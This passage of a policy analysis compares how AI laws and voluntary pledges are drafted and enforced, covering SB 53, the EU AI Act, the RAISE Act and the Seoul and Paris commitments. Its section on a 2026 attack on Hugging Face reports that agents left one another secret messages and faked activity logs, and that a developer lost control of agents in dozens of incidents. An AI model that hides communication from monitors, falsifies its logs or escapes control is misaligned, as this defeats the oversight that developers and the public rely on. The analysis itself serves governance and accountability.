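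The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have made the rules' starting date depend on when standards and other support were available. This would have given companies that disliked the rules a reason to prolong the drafting, since holding up a standard could have gained them extra months without any duty, whereas under the original timetable they risked having to comply without a standard. The final law sets fixed dates, which removes most of this incentive, although companies may now hope that another delay would lead to another postponement.

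The delay will have some lasting effects, because a provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without meeting those requirements, whereas under the original timetable they would have applied from the start.

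## Legislation: small drafting teams and majority votes

Legislatures are large bodies, but a few people usually write their bills. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener's office drafted two bills on the most advanced AI models. The first, SB 1047, passed both houses in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, became law in September 2025, after losing many of its stricter provisions.

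### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill's main duties in its analysis of SB 53. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board could have changed which models the law covered.

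If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

A total of 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto, but it has not overridden one for more than four decades.

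### Twenty-three experts write principles

Newsom then asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors and names 24 reviewers of the draft. The group also received more than 60 comments.

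This group was less than half the size of the EU's expert group on AI ethics, and no company had a seat on it. It still produced eight general principles, including one that thresholds should "align with sound governance goals". Bommasani and colleagues said they were not arguing for or against any bill. Newsom had asked for advice, so the kind of text the group produced again depended more on its task than on its size.

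Some of the advice was more specific. The group recommended that accident reporting start with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields had made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It said officials should then review the reports and revise the criteria, and lawmakers could consider giving them the power to widen the list. The group also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies can build risky models.

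### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

| Subject | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish and follow a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks; review it yearly; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
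| Risk assessments | Large developers | Publish summaries when releasing a new model, including how far outsiders took part |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state a summary of risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Basic information | All frontier developers | Publish each model's intended uses, languages, restrictions and similar details |
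| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |
| Public statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless in good faith and on reasonable grounds |
| Whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Do not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report certain dangers |

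A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause refers to large developers, so the duties on smaller ones appear to carry no fine.

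SB 53 does not set a safety standard for frameworks. A company has to explain how it approaches audits, for example, but could say that it does not use them. It must then follow whatever it has written, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The law still improves on the voluntary frameworks that Zhu studied, because a company that breaks its current framework risks a fine and one that weakens its framework must publish its reasons.

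### What came out before the vote

SB 53 was stricter in July 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee approved an earlier version by 10 votes to none, but amendments on 29 August and 5 September weakened it. The committee's later analysis lists the main changes and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns". The last row of the table adds one change from the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

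| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
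| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Sent to the state in confidence, as summaries |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Someone who steals them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the theft is an early warning of later harm.

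Only the last change made the bill stricter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing.

It is hard to say who secured each deletion. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for what. The legislature does not publish this either.

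The evidence about the whistleblower clause is better. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the governor's own experts had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well.

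Most opponents of SB 53 had no vote, and too few legislators voted no to block it. The bill passed the Assembly by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, which was 16 and eight more votes than it needed. A somewhat stricter bill could probably have passed too, although nobody knows how many members would have stopped supporting it. The greater risk was a second veto. Under majority rule, the median legislator determines how strict a bill can be, but only if the governor will sign it.

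A small drafting team therefore did not protect the text. It may even have made lobbying easier, since companies had only one senator's office and one governor to persuade. The public had only days to notice the last changes, whereas the EU code went through three published drafts over several months.

SB 53's new revenue threshold puts most of the bill's duties on five Bay Area companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In his veto message, Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, which is not a reason to exempt companies with lower revenue, and the experts had warned against thresholds of this kind. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations also objected to concentrating the duties this way. The simplest explanation for the threshold is probably that sparing smaller companies is politically easier than regulating them.

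The lower fine, with a maximum of $1 million, is for failing to publish, report or follow a framework. Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as imposing no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Victims would have to sue under other laws, as they could before. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore misleading when it divided the maximum fine by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life.

### New York and Illinois

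New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it, and both houses passed it in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. The New York bill was stricter on several points. Developers had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had occurred, and officials could read most of the passages that companies redacted. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

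OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. So did Leading the Future, a political fund that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, according to a *City & State New York* report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. She could do this because New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed.

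The sponsors resisted, and the San Francisco Public Press concluded that they had preserved the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability. That conclusion overstates what they kept, because the maximum fines fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed. Hochul's office announced the new maximums, $1 million and $3 million, when she signed the act in December 2025. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

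Illinois has since passed a law too. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that its lawmakers were considering requiring published safety protocols and annual third-party audits. California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 a few months later.

### An attack below the threshold

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

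| Kind of incident | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

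The last category deserves more attention than Snow's answer suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking skill, which is not obviously designed to provoke deception of the developer. Whether the behaviour showed a "materially" higher risk is a matter of judgement. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken, but his office did not change its position. It told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

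The reporting duty would get all six points on the earlier scale. It names the developer, uses mandatory language, and specifies an act and a deadline. An agency reviews the reports, and the attorney general can seek fines. Yet the state did not require a report on an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted two and a half days. The scale measures only how firmly a duty binds in the cases it covers, so a duty that covers almost no actual incidents can still get all six points.

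Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, a wider bill, would have caught the incident, though he wrote that bill and was running for Congress, so he is hardly neutral. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it would probably have applied, because it covered models that act without a user's request in a way that shows an increased risk. Even some of SB 53's supporters may have expected it to cover more. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, includes "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" among its examples of reportable incidents, and his office repeated those examples in a later release.

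Starting narrowly was defensible, since the governor's experts had recommended it, but they also advised revising the criteria as evidence came in. SB 53 gave no agency the power to add new kinds of incident, so only the legislature can do that. The fear of too many reports also looks exaggerated in this case. According to the lawsuit that California later filed, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, and an agency could read that many reports. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, so the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of them.

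OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. But Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026. His office made the subpoena public the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

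The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older and broader than SB 53, which is not the suit's main basis. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is section 3494 of the Civil Code, an 1872 provision that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

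SB 53 could still be relevant because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and two of Bonta's allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which may not include every internal policy, and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both duties apply whether or not an incident is reportable.

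OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the incidents.

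Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count far more violations, for example one for each misleading statement. These penalties probably matter less than the other requests, which include court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

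The case illustrates Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. SB 53's reporting duty is a rule, so its drafters had to decide in 2025 which incidents would matter, and they did not list an attack that hurt nobody. The nuisance law is a standard that can apply to conduct nobody foresaw, but OpenAI could not have looked up in advance which safeguards the law required. A judge will have to decide that after the attack, perhaps years later. Bonta has used his powers under the general laws, but he does not appear to have sought a fine under SB 53.

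A lawmaker could write a precise duty for known dangers and add a general clause for the rest, as in Europe's 1957 competition rules. SB 53 has the precise duty. Its July version came closer to having both, because it would at least have let the attorney general extend the law to more developers.

### Hundreds of legislators and a binding law

The EU AI Act is harder to reconcile with the view that large bodies write vague texts. It needed approval from the European Parliament, which then had 705 members, and from the Council, the EU's other lawmaking chamber, where ministers from 27 governments sat. The Act bans several uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

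Most of these people did not write the text. European Commission officials drafted the first version, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Small teams from the three institutions then reconciled the versions in closed meetings known as *trilogues*. Two members, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, led the Parliament's team, and Spain negotiated for the governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency. They reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

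The voting rule mattered as much as the small teams. The Council could pass the Act with the votes of 15 of the 27 governments if they represented at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If we ignore the population condition, the earlier formula gives an expected strictness of 13/28, or 0.46, when 15 of 27 governments must agree, and 1/28, or 0.04, when all 27 must agree.

France, Germany and Italy, which together had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, pushed for codes of conduct on general-purpose models. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population, so they were one short. They still had enough weight to be taken seriously, and codes of practice entered the Act, but they could not keep out legal duties for these models.

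All 27 governments endorsed the deal in February 2024, although the Council did not require unanimity. Under majority rule, a government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle for a concession and join the majority. Unanimous support therefore does not show that each government could have blocked the text.

The Act became stricter in some ways and weaker in others as more people worked on it. The final law added separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked, and raised the highest fine from 6 to 7 per cent of turnover. In exchange, governments secured exceptions for police use of facial recognition and kept national security out of the law. The negotiators also exempted some systems on the high-risk list if they posed no significant risk. Because the negotiations covered so many subjects, each side could give way on one and gain on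 another. The simple argument about the least willing member rules out such trades.

The legislators made the duties binding and gave regulators the power to impose fines, but they left much of the detail, such as how to test a model or keep a log, to committees of experts. It is far easier for a body of several hundred members to vote on whether companies must test their models than to write the tests.

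### Authority and size

One could object that legislatures make binding rules because constitutions authorise them to, whatever their size. Five UN diplomats could not fine OpenAI, while California's 120 legislators can authorise a fine even if some of them dislike it.

The objection is largely right, and California is an example. In 2018 the state legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 general statements from a conference of AI researchers the year before. The resolution gave developers no duties. Seven years later the legislature was the same size, but it had decided to make law, and it passed SB 53, which does impose duties.

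Authority is not sufficient, though. A legislature also needs a voting rule that lets it use that authority. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. The parliament had full authority to make law, but only one of its sessions passed any during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763.

Authority doesn't explain how strict a law is either. SB 1047 required audits and SB 53 does not, though both came from the same senator and legislature. The governor's veto and the companies' influence explain that difference much better than authority or size does.

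A legislature can also lose its authority over a subject. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. If a court struck down SB 53, California could no longer fine anyone for breaching it, however precise its duties are.

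## Voluntary promises agreed among a few companies and governments

No law backed any of the AI pledges that small groups of companies and governments have made since 2023. This suggests that limiting the number of parties is not enough to produce firm commitments. Seven companies made the first promises to the White House, and seven governments and the EU adopted the G7's code of conduct. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and fewer than 20 governments and companies signed the Paris declaration.

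### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. This is close to the procedure Naím recommended, in which a small group sets the terms and others join later if they accept them.

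The commitments expanded in scope as more companies joined. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never overtook its rivals had promised almost nothing. In September the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Without that change, they would probably have been irrelevant to most of the new signatories.

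But the commitments were loosely worded. Under the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original.

| Commitment | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
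|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 3 | Outsiders take part in the tests |
| Share information about risks | 4 | The company shares information with government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | The company has a programme to detect insider threats |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | The company offers bounties or prizes |
| Mark AI-generated content | 4 | The company marks audio robustly |
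| Report publicly on models | 7 | The company reports its models' limitations |
| Research risks to society | 4 | The company takes steps to protect children |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | The company supports training for students and workers |

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 decisions. For each one, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, safety frameworks and product policies. They also used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its publications showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

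The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (four indicators). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100 per cent, so most of the promises could be kept and documented.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned eight of the 48 possible points. The other 11 companies, including all that joined after July 2023, scored zero.

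Later signatories also tended to score lower overall. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and all six were among the original seven signatories. Several of the newcomers mostly do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect, and Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study. The lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the newcomers were less serious about their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for specific companies or for one part of the industry, such as model developers, instead of asking the same of everyone.

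### What the scores leave out

Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored zero on them. This matters most for weight security, because describing defences in detail may help an attacker. The 17 per cent score is better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promise than that companies left their models unprotected.

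The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so a company would have lost no points if a journalist had shown that its claims about itself were false. The scores average 30 indicators of very unequal importance. Seven cover public reporting and three cover weight security, so a company could ignore weight security completely and still score 90 per cent.

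The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. Leading developers were already testing their models and publishing reports on them before July 2023, and they might have continued without promising anything. To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to meet each part. The White House created no such procedure in 2023, although Wang and colleagues note that its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of their recommendations.

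Three years later, the promises that seven companies and one government made resemble the principles of much larger bodies, though they are worded more firmly. If the White House wanted all seven signatures, each company had a veto, which makes the resemblance less surprising. In that case, the earlier formula gives an expected strictness of 1/8 (0.13), compared with 0.46 for the 27 governments that voted on the EU AI Act by majority. A company that refused would have faced no duty, so it had little reason to accept a demanding text.

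### The G7's code and its questionnaire

In October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), together with the EU, adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They did so under a programme called the Hiroshima AI Process.

The code lists 11 actions for organisations, such as taking "appropriate measures" to identify and reduce risks and reporting publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. It specifies who should act, but it is voluntary and has no deadlines, checks or sanctions. It therefore scores about one point on the six questions, the same as the OECD's principles, which dozens of states accepted. Involving only seven governments did not make the text noticeably firmer, perhaps because the G7 also works by consensus and its members disagreed about how far to regulate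 AI.

Unlike the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code later acquired a reporting scheme. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the code, and it publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and notice when one avoids a question. It would have saved Wang and colleagues much of their searching. But answering is voluntary, so a company with poor practices can stay away, and the OECD does not audit the replies.

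### Seoul's deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are much more exact. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

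The promise to publish scores four points because it has an addressee, a firm verb, a measurable act and a deadline. It lacks only someone to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it. It is more precise than the first White House commitments, even though more than twice as many companies agreed to it.

One reason may be that the duty was easy to meet. Each company wrote its own framework and chose its own thresholds, so the 16 did not have to agree on how much risk was too much. A few of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already published such documents. The commitment is precise about having a framework but not about what the framework contains.

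Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. By that count, ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 had still not kept their simple promise to publish one. Their reasons may have differed, since some had stopped competing to build the most capable models.

The deadline made the failure easy to see, since checking whether a company had published a document by February 2025 did not require 30 indicators. It is harder to tell whether the companies that published have kept to what they wrote. Zhu found that most material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which suggests that the frameworks are not stable. The EU code and California's SB 53 now require frameworks from many of the same companies, so a newer count may reflect compliance with the law rather than with the voluntary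 promise if it includes frameworks published in 2026.

### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, according to Stanciuc, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Macron wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone. However, the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

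Press reports counted six countries and ten companies, which matches the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). That list appeared on the day of the meeting, with a note that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. A list that Government.nl published the next day has nine countries and nine companies.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
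|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the later list. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both refer to an urgent need for results in "risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits "and verification". This difference in wording has no practical effect because it appears only in the preamble. It would be serious in a treaty, where parties need to know exactly which text they have accepted.

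### The Paris declaration clause by clause

The declaration has three headings: evaluating models, responsibility, and sharing information. The table lists the main promises under them.

| Promise | Who makes it | Verb | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating models | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | A date and any agreed content |
| Publish findings of evaluations that are not sensitive | Everyone | "agree to publish" | A date, and a rule for what is sensitive |
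| Comply with national safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure" | The standards, in countries that have none |
| Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | A duty to act |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | A date, an audience and a level of detail |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to", where appropriate | A test of what is appropriate |
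| Install ways to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | A date, and a test that they work |
| Deal with people who strip out a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | A duty to act |
| Create a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | "are committed to working on" | A point at which the work is finished |
| Share information about serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" | A duty to report |
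| Give whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | A date |

None of the promises has a deadline. National authorities and independent evaluators have a role in checking whether signatories comply with safety standards, but only where the authorities have set or recognised such standards. The text contains nothing about who chooses the evaluators. The word "must" appears once, in a sentence on what a company's internal governance must include, but developers only "recognize the importance" of this.

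"Where appropriate" and "as appropriate" each occur once, both in the promise to support independent evaluation. The same sentence begins with a promise to disclose capabilities and risks, without either qualifier. Developers were thus willing to commit unconditionally to describing their own models, but not to letting other people test them. Disclosure is less demanding because the company decides what to write.

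The promise about shutdown mechanisms is the firmest one that developers make. It scores three points because it says who it applies to, uses a firm verb, and describes an act that is arguably measurable, since an inspector could ask a company to demonstrate that it can stop a model. It also applies during training and internal use, when it is disputed whether the EU AI Act applies.

The words "within their control" limit the promise. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot stop it, so the promise does little about copies of such models after release. The declaration also sets no time limit for a shutdown. A company could satisfy the wording with a procedure that takes a week, which would be of little use against an agent attacking another company's servers.

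The governments' promise to offer channels for whistleblowers is about as firm. Any employee could check whether a channel exists, and a government can set one up without any other signatory's agreement.

None of the signatories appears to have replied to the French group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA's newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures* had objected that under the EU AI Act, developers assess themselves against risk thresholds they have set, which is consistent with the complaint. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

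The Paris signatories describe the declaration as laying foundations, and the promised common framework could eventually contain the missing details. But they could have set a date for the framework without settling its contents. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had accepted a deadline two and a half years earlier, and the declaration's preamble cites those commitments.

### Reputation and reporting

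A public promise with no penalties still has some force if people can tell when a company breaks it, because the company risks embarrassment in front of customers, employees and governments. The deadline set in Seoul made a broken promise easy to spot, but wording such as "where appropriate" makes one nearly impossible to identify.

Reputation has less effect on companies that never signed. CeSIA's newsletter reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, without publishing any safety evaluation. Moonshot was not among the 20 companies that had made the Seoul commitments, so critics could call the release careless but could not accuse the company of breaking a promise. A pledge can put the companies that sign it at a disadvantage, because critics can check whether they did what they promised.

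Regular reporting can strengthen the effect by letting journalists and researchers compare reports from year to year. It works best if someone checks the reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies' disclosures be verifiable. Neither the White House commitments nor the Hiroshima questionnaire ensures this.

### From promise to law

Legislators can also make a voluntary promise legally binding. The companies and the administration both presented the White House commitments as temporary, to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. SB 53 wrote a rough version of the Seoul commitments into law by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

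The earlier promise probably made the law easier to pass. Companies that had already written a framework had little extra work to do, and they could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. But lawmakers may find it easiest to require what the leading companies already do, in which case the companies' own promises determine how strict the law is. Neither SB 53 nor the Seoul commitments sets a level of safety that a framework has to meet.

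Voluntary commitments can also outlast binding rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed some mandatory requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments. For a while, this was of some use to anyone who wanted to hold companies to their promises, but they had only those promises to rely on.

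### Consumer-protection law

A promise that carries no penalty of its own may still expose a company to laws against misleading the public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long counted broken privacy promises among them. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement led to a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

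The Facebook case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the large penalty came only after further misconduct, eight years after the settlement.

Applying the same law to AI safety pledges would be harder. A regulator generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. A false advertising claim about independent testing might qualify if it led a bank to buy an AI system. But few customers are likely to have chosen a chatbot because its developer told the White House that it protected model weights.

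State laws that are not specific to AI may offer another way to enforce companies' promises. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim under such a law that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If the claim succeeds, other developers will have reason to check whether their public statements about safety are true.

Companies will also have reason to make those statements less exact. A court can easily decide whether a company broke a promise to run a named test 30 days before release, but it would struggle with a promise to test "where appropriate". As long as promises are voluntary, a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer or vaguer ones. A law that requires companies to publish specific information leaves them less room to do this.

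## One duty compared across the documents, and what explains the differences

The documents are hard to rank as wholes because they cover different subjects, so comparing how each one treats the same duty is fairer. Reporting serious incidents is a good choice because the act is simple and the attacks of 2026 show how the duties work in practice.

The table applies the six questions (addressee, mandatory verb, measurable act, deadline, outside check and sanction) to what each text contains on incidents.

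| Text | Size of the body | Duty | Deadline | Recipient | Sanction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Over 50 experts; 48 states and the EU | None | — | — | — | 0 |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 24 experts; 193 states | None | — | — | — | 0 |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | 7 governments and the EU | "Work towards" reporting incidents | None | Industry, governments, civil society and academia | None | 1 |
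| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | None | — | — | — | 0 |
| EU code, 2025 | 13 drafters; about 1,000 consulted | Report serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Fines under the AI Act | 6 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | One senator's office; 120 legislators | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million per violation | 6 |
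| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Sponsors' offices; 213 legislators | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 6 |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | "Recognize the value" of sharing information | None | None named | None | 1 |

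A zero means that the text contains no duty to report incidents, not even a vague one. UNESCO's members agreed that governments should have harms from AI investigated and put right, but a company could respect that without ever telling an authority about an incident. The Seoul companies promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws to them, rather than to report incidents themselves.

The Hiroshima code gets one point for naming an addressee, organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and the Paris declaration gets one for naming its signatories. In the declaration's sentence about incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing "timely information" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A generous reader might still add a second point because, under one heading in the text published by Government.nl, the signatories "are committed to" information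 sharing and reporting.

### What the three firm duties require

The EU code is the most detailed. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights law. The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

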